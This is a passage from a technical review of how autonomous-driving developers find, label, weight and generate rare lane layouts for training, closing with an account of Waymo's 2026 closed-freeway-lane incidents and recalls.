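*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the hand-written rules with a vision-language model. The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional, took more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered. Gemini 3.1 Pro processed one front-camera frame per second, described the scene and the car's behaviour, listed anything unusual, and scored each clip from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, so the experts must have reviewed roughly 24,500.

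Motional's 81.72% precision isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 30%, because the two filters started from different material. Waymo's started from raw logs, while Motional's started from a pool from which engineers had already removed much of the routine driving. Gemini classed only 44.3% of what was left as normal. As the precision formula shows, a pool richer in rare scenes raises precision even if the filter is no better.

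The more important difference is that an unusual element counts towards the score only if it clearly changes what the car does, for example by making it brake, wait or change lanes. If the unusual conditions don't change the car's behaviour, the clip gets a 3 or 4 and is filtered out. This rule makes sense because a clip of a car driving normally past a fire engine parked across the road is of little use for training a planner, even though the scene is rare.

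For lane perception, the same rule discards useful examples. If a car enters a reversible lane under a green arrow and drives through at a steady speed, the layout is unusual but nothing happens, so the clip scores 3 or 4. The clip still shows what an open reversible lane looks like. The instructions to Gemini list contraflow as an unusual traffic pattern, and also list roadworks with "temporary geometry not in map", so the model could identify the layout correctly and still score the clip too low to keep.

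The rule can also distort what the model learns. Suppose a fleet passes a reversible lane 700 times when it is open to the car and 300 times when it is closed. Drivers hesitate on 30 of the closed passes and 5 of the open ones, and the filter keeps only those 35. The lane was closed in 30% of the 1,000 passes but in 86% of the clips kept. A network that can't detect the signal would therefore treat the lane as closed most of the time. This error caused by the filter is the safer one, but a different pattern of hesitation could bias the network toward treating the lane as open.

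Errors that the car doesn't detect are even harder for this kind of filter to catch. A car may drive down a lane that is closed to it with no change in behaviour. The scoring instructions cover wrong-way driving and severe rule conflicts, so Gemini could flag the clip, but only if it detected the error that the car missed.

### Labelling with hindsight

A labeller working from a recorded clip knows things that the car didn't know at the time. In one frame, for example, a truck hides the start of a row of cones. Four seconds later the truck has moved, and the camera shows that the left lane is closed. The labeller can attach "left lane closed" to the earlier frame, and the network then learns to predict the closure from whatever early signs that frame contains, such as a warning board or brake lights.

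This works when the early frame contains such signs. If it doesn't, the network learns from the label to guess, as with the two identical photographs of a reversible lane. Waymo's labellers partly avoid this problem by choosing a frame in which the critical event is already visible.

Software can do much of the labelling. For nuReasoning, Motional's offline perception system combined laser scans from many frames to determine the position and speed of surrounding objects, which is easier after the drive than during it. If 40 cars have driven down the same street, their paths also show where the usable lanes are, even if snow or parked vehicles hid the lane markings from some of them.

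But pooling data from many passes assumes that the road stayed the same. Suppose 28 of the 40 cars used a reversible lane towards the city and 12 used it away from the city. A majority vote would label the lane as running towards the city, which is wrong for 12 passes, or 30%. Grouping the passes by time of day fixes this if the lane reverses on a regular schedule.

Earlier passes over a road don't help label a lane that appears at short notice. *AI算准车流，车道随“峰”而变* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), describes police in Hebei province setting up a reversible lane on a motorway during the October 2026 holiday traffic. They put out 500 cones, several signs and temporary markings in 20 minutes, then opened an 80-metre section of the central barrier so that cars heading for Beijing could use the other side. Passes from an hour earlier would give the wrong direction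 for that lane. A labelling system would have to detect that the road had changed and then discard those passes.

Hindsight can also turn a driver's mistake into a label that looks correct. When Gemini drafted explanations for nuReasoning, it was instructed to treat the path the car actually took as the truth. If the images, traffic signals or map seemed to contradict that path, Gemini was to interpret the scene in whatever way made sense of the path. If a car went the wrong way down a reversible lane, this instruction favours an explanation in which the lane was open.

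Human experts then checked the drafts, which should remove many such errors. Before correction, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the explanations of what the car did and 76.11% of the judgements about what else it could have done. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the future path can still bias an explanation, and that some of the model's tendencies may remain after review. They had no explanations written from scratch by people for comparison. UniUGP's developers also gave a model the future path when it wrote its reasoning, then corrected the results by hand.

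Whoever controls the clips or the labels could also corrupt them on purpose, a danger that a later section covers along with other attacks.

### What manufacturers say they do

The companies' own accounts describe similar loops, though nearly all the evidence for how well they work comes from the companies themselves.

**Tesla** relies on cars that customers drive. Elluswamy showed clips of rare events that triggers had caught during manual driving, and said the company uses the same methods to assemble balanced test sets, since a random sample would be mostly dull motorway driving. He also showed a Tesla crossing to the oncoming side of a road to avoid a puddle, as an example of judgement that is hard to write as a rule. The clip is a reasonable argument for learning from people, but it also shows why a trigger for "car enters an oncoming lane" would collect a lot of sensible driving as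 well as errors. He gave no figures for how many cases Tesla's triggers catch or miss.

Waymo now learns mainly from its driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives to that behaviour, trains the driving model on them, tests the new version in simulation, and releases it after a safety review. The Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from a single large model. If that model misreads a reversible lane, all three could plausibly make the same mistake, although a separate check on the car verifies each planned path.

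Waymo also uses a slower vision-language model for rare scenes, and gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Waymo (2026) describes the same division between fast and slow processing. Such a model might well be able to read a sign listing a reversible lane's hours, but Waymo doesn't claim this.

**Mobileye** puts the most emphasis on choosing data carefully. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, and argues that more data is necessary but not sufficient. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support this with a scaling rule in which a model's error falls in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the amount of data. If α is 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data and a model larger by the same factor. Nobody has tested such a rule over nearly that wide a range, so the figure is best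 read as an illustration. The general claim that more data from ordinary driving helps less and less is much easier to accept.

Meteor is a software agent that examines the current model's failures and proposes a cause in words. In one example, the model seemed to overlook pedestrians whose head or legs were hidden. Meteor then searches the index for similar clips and runs the model on them. If the error on those clips is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips for training. If there are too few real clips, another tool generates more.

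This test is sensible because it separates a repeatable weakness from one odd frame, but Meteor has two limits that matter for lanes. It starts from failures on labelled training data, so it can't find an error that is also in the label. It also handles only failures that it can describe in words and find again. Mobileye presents this as a deliberate choice not to chase "black swan" events that will hardly recur. Reversible lanes should be easy to describe and find again, but a half-erased line that looks like a lane edge from only one angle may not be.

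Chinese makers give less detail. *Two Lanes Merge on China's Road to Autonomous Driving* (Zhai and Bellart, 2026) describes electric-car companies such as XPeng adding automation step by step, with a "vast trove of data" from the cars they have sold. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports Li Auto's view that data was decisive while its models learned by imitating drivers. In March 2026, the company presented MindVLA-o1, a model that also trains by trial and error, and described its own simulator (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The market-research publisher GII credits XPeng with a thirteenfold increase in the distance between driver interventions on complicated small roads, after a November 2025 update aimed at narrow alleys and unmarked streets. These are company claims repeated by the trade press or market researchers, and should be treated as unverified.

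The Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye accounts above don't mention reversible lanes. Neither does 天极网's *辅助驾驶新版本扎堆来袭* (2026), a Chinese trade-press preview of updates from NIO, Xiaomi, XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei that draws partly on leaks. It mentions late lane choices, potholes and car-park barriers. The companies may still be collecting examples of reversible lanes, since a talk or blog post can't list every trigger, but their public statements don't show how many examples they have or how well their cars handle these lanes.

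## Generating rare layouts and giving them weight in training

A fleet search might find 300 clips of reversible lanes for a training set of a million clips. At 0.03% of the data, they hardly affect the average loss. A developer can give the layout more weight by repeating those clips, by editing or simulating roads to get new examples, or by using a learned model to generate video of roads that nobody filmed.

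### Repeating real examples

The simplest method changes the loss. Each training example gets a weight wᵢ, and training drives down

Σ wᵢ · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. Raising the weight of the rare clips has much the same effect as drawing them more often, which engineers call oversampling. To raise the 300 clips from 0.03% to 3% of a million draws, the training program has to draw each one 100 times per pass, or 30,000 draws in total.

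If the model gets all the rare clips wrong and errs on 2% of ordinary ones, the rare clips' contribution to the average error rises from 0.03 percentage points to 3, while all the ordinary driving contributes 1.94. Correcting the errors on reversible lanes would now lower the average error more than correcting every error on ordinary driving.

However, repetition adds no new information. If the 300 clips come from 12 reversible lanes, then after 20 passes the network has trained 2,000 times on each clip and 50,000 times on each lane. It can lower its loss by recognising the 12 streets from their shopfronts, and it will then do badly on a thirteenth. A developer can check for this by keeping every clip of, for example, three lanes out of training and testing on those, but this leaves a quarter fewer sites for training when there are already few.

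Oversampling also raises false alarms, because the network trains as if reversible lanes were about 100 times as common as they are. Suppose an unlit box on an overhead gantry belongs to a reversible lane only 1% of the time. Let q be that 1%, and let k be the ratio between how often a rare clip and an ordinary clip appear, which is about 103 here (100 against 0.97). The best possible output after oversampling is

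kq / (kq + 1 − q) ≈ 51%

A planner that acts on the more likely answer would treat the lane as reversible every time it detected such a box, and would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The developer can correct this by dividing the odds in the network's output by 103. The developer may prefer to keep part of the bias, since avoiding an open lane is usually a smaller mistake than entering a closed one, although braking hard for a closure that isn't there can also cause a crash.

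Weighting also doesn't help when the image doesn't contain the information the model needs. In the earlier example of identical morning and evening photographs, the lane ran in the car's direction in 70% of them. If the developer gives the evening images triple weight, the best output falls from 70% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or 44%. The car would then stay out of the lane all day, which is safer, but it still couldn't tell morning from evening.

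Developers usually choose the proportions of training data by judgement and trial. The last training stage of *UniUGP*, for instance, mixes the data from its three earlier stages in fixed shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

### Editing a recorded road

Developers can edit recordings to produce layouts that the fleet never encountered. For example, they can turn one lane of an ordinary four-lane street into a reversible lane running the other way. To do this, they reverse the order of the points in the lane's centreline and connect both ends to different lanes in the table of lane connections. They then repaint the lane's boundaries as broken double yellow lines and add an overhead signal showing a red X. To close a lane instead, they place cones along a taper whose length comes from the FHWA formula.

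The developer also has to replace the label, because the recorded driver may have driven straight through what is now a closed lane. A planner can compute a new path from the edited lane map, since it doesn't have to perceive the scene. Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the driving model practises in the simulated scene and receives a reward for getting through safely.

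The rest of the scene must match the edit. If the developer reverses a lane but leaves the recorded cars driving in the original direction, the example teaches the network to ignore the signal.

A developer editing a scene can render the same street twice, with the same sun, shadows and traffic, and change only the overhead signal from a green arrow to a red X. The network can't use a shortcut based on the time of day to tell the two images apart, so it has to use the signal. A fleet will almost never record such a pair, which gives editing an advantage over collection that seems underrated. The pair only helps if the rendered arrow is as small and blurred as it would be in a real camera image.

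There are two established ways to render an edited scene. One is to use a graphics engine, which gives full control over the road, but Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, point out that simulators built this way often lack realism and take a lot of engineering to extend to rare cases. The other is to reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from recordings. The reconstruction looks far more realistic near the original camera positions, but degrades when the simulated car moves away from them. This makes lane closures difficult to render, because a new closure sends the car where the recording vehicle didn't go.

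World Engine, from the research group OpenDriveLab, finds critical events in driving logs and reconstructs them as interactive scenes. It then generates harder variants of the scenes and trains the driving model on these variants with reinforcement learning. The variants change how the surrounding traffic behaves, so they would not by themselves teach a car about leftover paint.

Simulated examples can also correct an imbalance in real data. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model trained on real logs drove poorly in closed-loop tests, where its own output steers the car, even though the tests used the same scenes as the logs. The study attributes this to the training set, in which about a third of the samples contained only speeding up or slowing down. Adding synthetic data led to more reasonable driving. This supports rebalancing in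 general, though the imbalance was in manoeuvres rather than lane layouts.

### Generating video with a learned model

A driving world model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of video how road scenes look and change, and can then generate new video. Developers control what it generates with inputs such as a text description, a road layout or the car's next movement.

Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA generate driving video from an HD map and the positions of other road users. They draw the lane lines, road edges, signs and signals as simple coloured shapes from the camera's viewpoint, and a video model fills in a realistic scene that follows those shapes. A language model rewrites the scene's description for different weather and times of day, giving seven versions of each clip, and a vision-language model discards clips with visible faults, about 3% of the total. The clips don't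 need manual labelling because the map used to generate them already contains the lanes.

They then trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without additions, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. Its F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Plus real clips altered with simple image filters | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
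| Plus generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for the generated clips because the detectors in the lower two rows appear to have had about twice as much training as the one in the top row. Each of their training passes included an extra clip for every real one. Compared with the filters, the overall gain from generated clips is 0.020 instead of 0.034. The gain also shrinks as the amount of real data grows. In fog, generated clips raised the score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000.

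The larger problem for rare layouts is that the lanes never changed. Ren and colleagues told the language model to keep each scene's original layout and alter only the weather, surroundings and time of day. The experiment therefore shows that a detector gains from seeing the same lanes in more conditions. Their method also accepts hand-drawn maps, so a developer could give it a contraflow or a closed lane, but they report no test of this. Their clips last only about four seconds, while a car travelling at a taper's design speed needs about eight seconds to pass a full taper for a 12-foot lane.

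They also ran a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer with a few rare clips would do. They trained a model to predict the car's path and found it was weak on sharp left turns and around pedestrians and cyclists. They collected 1,000 unlabelled real clips of these situations, set 400 aside for testing, and generated about 3,000 weather variants from the rest. When generated clips made up about 2% of the training data, the model's path error fell from 1.269 to 1.186 on left turns and from 0.774 to 0.692 around pedestrians and cyclists, while its error on other driving barely changed.

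That result is encouraging for a small addition, but Ren and colleagues didn't compare the addition with repeating the real clips. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving those situations more weight in training rather than from the new images.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism more broadly in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*. Earlier studies often trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, which gave it twice as many training passes as the detector trained on real data alone. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the passes for the real-only detector too, it scored 38.4 out of 100 for finding objects. Detectors trained with data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

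Their own method, Dream4Drive, which inserts three-dimensional objects into real video, had a small advantage, at 38.7. With half as many passes its advantage was larger, 36.1 against 34.5, so longer training on real data removed most of the benefit. Dream4Drive's object library includes traffic cones, which a developer could use to build a taper. The developer would still have to correct the lane labels, since the experiments measured how well models find and track objects, not lanes.

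### What the companies have published

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generator built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It produces matching camera images and laser scans, and engineers can control it with text, with the car's own driving, or by changing the positions of other road users, the state of traffic signals and the road layout. In principle, these controls give developers what they need to generate reversible lanes, but the published examples mostly show extreme weather, animals and strange objects, along with a few vehicles facing or driving the wrong way. Waymo reports no measured improvement on real roads.

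Tesla's simulator, described earlier, also generates video. The improvement Elluswamy showed in his 2025 talk happened in that simulator, not on a road.

*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a video generator from Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models. The generator produces video for several cameras at once, in British, American and German surroundings, and covers both common and rare situations. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports Wayve's claim that test results from the successor, GAIA-3, closely match those from real driving. EVMagz attributes the finding to early internal tests. If the finding holds up, it would be valuable for testing, but it wouldn't show that training on generated layouts improves driving.

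NVIDIA has published the most detailed measurements. They show better lane detection on real recorded video, but they don't show that a car drives better.

### The situations an agent-driven simulator left out

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually clearly how people chose which rare situations to simulate. Annotators listed about 80 types from their own driving experience. The team kept more than 50 and built over 230 scenes from them. In the simulator, language models follow written instructions to control each pedestrian and driver, such as a child running after a ball or a police officer directing traffic.

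They dropped the types that the simulator could not easily reproduce, especially those that depend on appearance rather than behavior, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. None of the remaining types concerns lane markings. The closest are workers moving cones to clear a space and police telling drivers to change lanes.

This was a sensible choice for testing planners. The planners received a correct map and a list of nearby road users instead of camera images, and they hadn't trained on the new scenes. The best planner scored 0.651 out of 1 on a measure that combines progress with safety, so the behavioural cases are hard even without perception errors.

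Unusual markings, though, are difficult entirely because of how they look, and a half-erased line can't mislead a planner that receives the true lane map. Passing a test that supplies this map therefore doesn't show whether the car can tell old paint from new. A developer could put a false lane into the map and see how the planner reacts, but they would first need to know which false lanes the camera system reports. More than 50 of the 80 types were kept, but almost none of the types that depend on appearance were covered.

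For ten types of scripted event whose outcomes could be checked by software, the simulated people did what the instructions intended in 88.9% of runs. A developer who trained on such scenes would have to find and remove the other 11%, or their labels would describe events that never happened.

### Variations that nobody specified

A scene editor with six settings for a lane closure, such as cone spacing, taper length and paint wear, and five values for each, can produce 5⁶ = 15,625 different scenes. These scenes differ only in the settings that someone thought to include, so the count makes the data look more varied than it is. If nobody added a setting for the scars left by a grinding machine, for example, none of the scenes contains them.

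A learned generator is less rigid because it learns details from video that no engineer listed, but it learns them in proportion to how often they appear. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generators trained on driving data struggle with rare events for this reason, so they started from a model trained on tens of millions of general video clips. Waymo makes the same argument for Genie 3. The argument is plausible for tornadoes and elephants, which appear in plenty of videos, but close-up footage of a badly removed lane line is probably much scarcer.

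The controls can also omit important features of a road layout. The layouts that Ren and colleagues released have categories for lane lines, road edges, signals, signs, and objects such as cars, riders and animals, but none for cones or leftover paint. A user can request cones in a text prompt but has little control over where each one stands, and their positions determine which lane is open.

The quality filter may also discard useful clips. Its instructions list distorted shapes, texture glitches and other visual errors as grounds for rejection. A line that fades out halfway along and reappears a metre to the left could look like a rendering fault, so the filter might reject an example the developer wanted. Ren and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

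Generative models can also search for scenes that a driving model gets wrong, as a later section describes. This search depends less on a list of scenes written in advance, but it can't find scenes that the generative model is unable to generate.

### Rendered images and camera images

Rendered images differ from camera images in noise, glare, blur, the texture of asphalt and many other small ways, and a network can pick up on any of them. The most direct measure of the damage is

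gap = error on real images after training on rendered ones − error on real images after training on real ones

with the same scenes, labels and amount of training in both cases. None of the experiments above measures this for unusual lanes, though several measure something close to it.

The LanEvil++ result discussed earlier concerns the opposite direction, with a detector trained on real images and tested on simulated roads. Further training on clean simulated images raised the detector's F1 score by nearly 15 points, though part of the gain may come from adapting to the simulator's different roads rather than to its visual appearance.

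Ren and colleagues tested whether generated video helps train an object detector for real images. They took 1,000 real clips with hand-labelled vehicles and added generated video based on the maps and traffic of 52,000 other recorded scenes. The detector trained on this mix did about as well as one trained on 9,300 hand-labelled real clips. The generated images were therefore realistic enough to be useful for training, but they also added 52,000 arrangements of roads and vehicles. To isolate the effect of the gap between generated and real images, the team would have had to train on the original recordings of those scenes too.

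NVIDIA's OmniDreams (2026) is a newer generator that responds to the car's actions in real time. In the first of its two checks, an existing lane detector run on the generated frames had an F1 score of 0.828 against the map that controlled them. This shows that the generated lines are mostly where the map puts them, but the check doesn't measure how closely worn paint in the video resembles worn paint on a road.

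In the second, four driving models drove the same 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in a simulator that reconstructs real streets, and ranked in the same order in both. NVIDIA reasonably treats the reconstruction as a stand-in for the real recording near the original path. But a car avoiding a new lane closure would end up far from that path, where the comparison is only between two simulators. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

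The gap between rendered and real images is especially risky when a developer generates only the rare cases. If every closed lane in the training set is rendered and every open lane comes from a camera, the network can separate them perfectly by the texture of the asphalt. It would score well on a test set built the same way but fail at real closures, where the asphalt looks like that of the open lanes in its training set. Rendering the same streets with the lane open removes this shortcut. The developer still needs to test the network on real closures left out of training to find out whether it has learned to recognize closures by their cones.

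## How deployed cars have failed on unusual lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. Much of the public information about these incidents comes from recall filings, which the manufacturer writes and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, publishes. In a recall, the manufacturer declares a safety defect and commits to a remedy. For driverless taxis, the remedy is usually a software update, and the cars often stay in service.

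### Waymo's closed-lane incidents in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. It had tested the cars over millions of miles of public, closed and simulated roads to gather enough examples, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Waymo was already searching its driving logs for road closures, as described earlier, so its engineers knew roadworks were difficult.

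On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Contractors had planned these closures in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes to help the cars detect and respond to closures.

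On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride that month with merging lanes, construction signs and police lights ahead. He said the car "sped up" and police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

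Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. These were all the vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo began updating their software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The return seems to have been gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it only on 29 July. Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September.

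Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article about the later recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, attributes these entries to the cars' failure to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On 6 November Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, to keep them away from such closures. On 9 November three more cars drove into a work area marked with cones, and Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

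California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's from freeways starting 11 November. It called their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

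One of the incidents behind the ban involved three Waymos that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, from Poland, dates it to 5 November, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week. That week would fit the three entries of 9 November, but KQED also places an incident of 6 November in it, so its dating is imprecise. If the three cars entered on 5 November, Waymo had not yet tightened its limits, and the incident is not evidence that the new limits failed.

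On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes (26E086), covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and another over intersections where a person directs traffic. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the closed-lane remedy was unfinished, while the traffic-direction update had been complete since 6 November. The unfinished remedy casts doubt on a journalist's suggestion, in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), that Waymo had already released a fix for the freeway problems. The cars were still off freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

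### Recognising a closure and respecting it

Waymo said in its June filing that in the seven May entries the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not say how many entries had each cause. In all six Phoenix entries the cars did not recognise signs, so recognition failed in at least 6 of the 13 events listed.

To recognise a coned-off lane, an automated car has to treat widely spaced cones as one continuous boundary, even though there is plenty of room to drive between them. Under federal guidance, cones along a closed lane may stand up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit, which allows gaps of 120 feet (37 metres) at 60 mph. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports the view of Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie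 Mellon University, that Waymo now has trouble with subtle details such as a gap between two cones.

A car with a perfect lane map could still enter the closed lane if its planner gave the closure too little weight. Suppose a planner scores each path by multiplying the probability of each problem by a penalty:

cost = Σ (probability of problem × penalty)

Staying in the open lane carries a 20% chance of hitting debris, with a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 20. Moving between the cones carries a 90% chance of entering a closed lane, with a penalty of 10, so the expected penalty is 9. The planner therefore chooses the closed lane. Even if better perception raised the 90% to 100%, the expected penalty would rise only to 10, and the car would still go in. To keep the car out at 90%, an engineer would have to raise the penalty for entering a closed lane above about 22.

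These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such risks. The example shows why more labelled images of cones would address only part of the fault in the June filing. An end-to-end model may learn how to balance hazards from training examples instead of using a penalty that someone set. Clips of drivers waiting behind debris beside a closed lane could then help, because they show the model both where the closure is and what to do.

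The June update addressed both causes. Waymo told NHTSA that it had improved recognition of freeway construction zones, given those zones more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down helps even when recognition is uncertain, because it leaves more time to correct a mistake. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to allow more help from remote staff.

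Remote help is harder to use at freeway speed. In the KJZZ interview, Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, pointed out that delays matter much more at 70 mph than on city streets. A car at that speed covers about 31 metres each second, so if remote staff took five seconds to assess the scene and reply, the car would travel more than 150 metres unless it slowed down.

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, a kind of closure Californians call a traffic break. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and officers moved their cruisers to block it, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The lane markings still showed open lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down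 behind the police anyway. A car needs a similar default for closures it cannot classify.

The recall for directed traffic involved a failure to retain an instruction. In May a Waymo recognised a police officer's signal to stop and waited at an intersection. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the road ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. More training images of officers would have helped little, because the car had identified the signal correctly but didn't keep obeying it after the officer disappeared from view. A reversible lane can pose the same problem when the car passes under the overhead arrow and can no longer detect it.

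### Wrong lanes at other companies and in earlier crashes

Waymo's cars have also made driving errors where there were no cones. In December 2025 one drove the wrong way in Austin, and Potter mentions recordings of the company's cars veering into oncoming traffic. A recording shows the car's position but rarely the cause of the error. The lane map may have had the wrong direction of travel, or the planner may have routed the car across the line to get around something.

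Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the yellow centre line near intersections or stop in front of oncoming traffic. It counted 62 such incidents between late August and early December, and reported no collisions. Zoox compared some of the manoeuvres to common human driving behaviour, such as turning wide. This suggests that at least some of the incidents resulted from the cars' choice of path, and not necessarily from misreading the lanes.

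In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some reports described cars crossing double yellow lines while going straight, or trying to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite wrong-way signs. Much of this evidence comes from drivers' complaints, which can't be used to calculate a failure rate because many drivers correct an error without reporting it and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system handled the same layouts correctly.

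In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, steered into the wedge between the through lanes and a left-hand exit in Mountain View, California. Neither the system nor the driver corrected the error. The car had been following another vehicle, and when it no longer detected one ahead, it sped up towards the speed its driver had set. It hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

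The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and attributed the car's steering to limits in Autopilot's vision software. It also found that the driver did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The impact was worse because the highway agency had not repaired the barrier after an earlier crash. This is the clearest case here of a car misreading a lane, and it happened at an ordinary exit that thousands of drivers passed every day.

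### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall. The June filing lists none for the earlier events either, though driving at speed through a construction zone makes a collision more likely, according to the filing. This counts in Waymo's favour, but there were few events. Even if each of the 11 autumn entries had carried an independent one-in-ten chance of a collision, there would have been about a 31% chance of no collisions at all.

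The company's broader record covers far more driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that the company's safety data show it is already making roads safer. In June, Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported Waymo's own figure of 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the claimed reduction as thirteenfold, which is roughly the same.

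*Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (Los Angeles Times, May 2025) cited data from the insurer Swiss Re as showing that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. The article's detailed figures, including 78% fewer injury crashes, came from Waymo's own data. All of these figures predate Waymo's freeway service for paying customers.

Even if the 92% figure is right, it is weak evidence of how well Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes. It averages over all of Waymo's driving, much of it on city streets, and it counts crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash. Waymo could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse than them at recognising a lane closure. The DMV's ban is consistent with this, since it removed the cars from freeways but left them on other streets.

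### What repair by update achieved

Waymo's changes in 2026 did not all work in the same way, and the time before the next known entry varied widely:

| Change | Next known entry into a closed lane |
|---|---|
| Operational changes after the April incidents | 18 May |
| Software update, with freeway driving resuming from 25 June | 1 October or later |
| Tighter operating limits on 6 November | 9 November |

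Koopman criticised the early part of this record in June. He argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had three times applied a quick fix, kept operating, and then had further incidents, involving flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones. He also asked whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning made its fixes less reliable. That is a reasonable question, but it cannot be answered from the June filing, because a system with separate perception and planning can also miss a cone or give a closure too little weight.

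The autumn entries support his general criticism, but of the changes in the table, only the June update is known to have altered the driving software. The April changes mainly concerned information about closures and the response to them, while the November limits restricted where the cars could go. The failures of those two measures show how hard it is to keep cars away from every temporary closure, but they are weak evidence about retraining. The June update is a more direct test. The cars entered lanes marked by cones again after it, so the later failures cannot all have come from cues that Waymo had never encountered.

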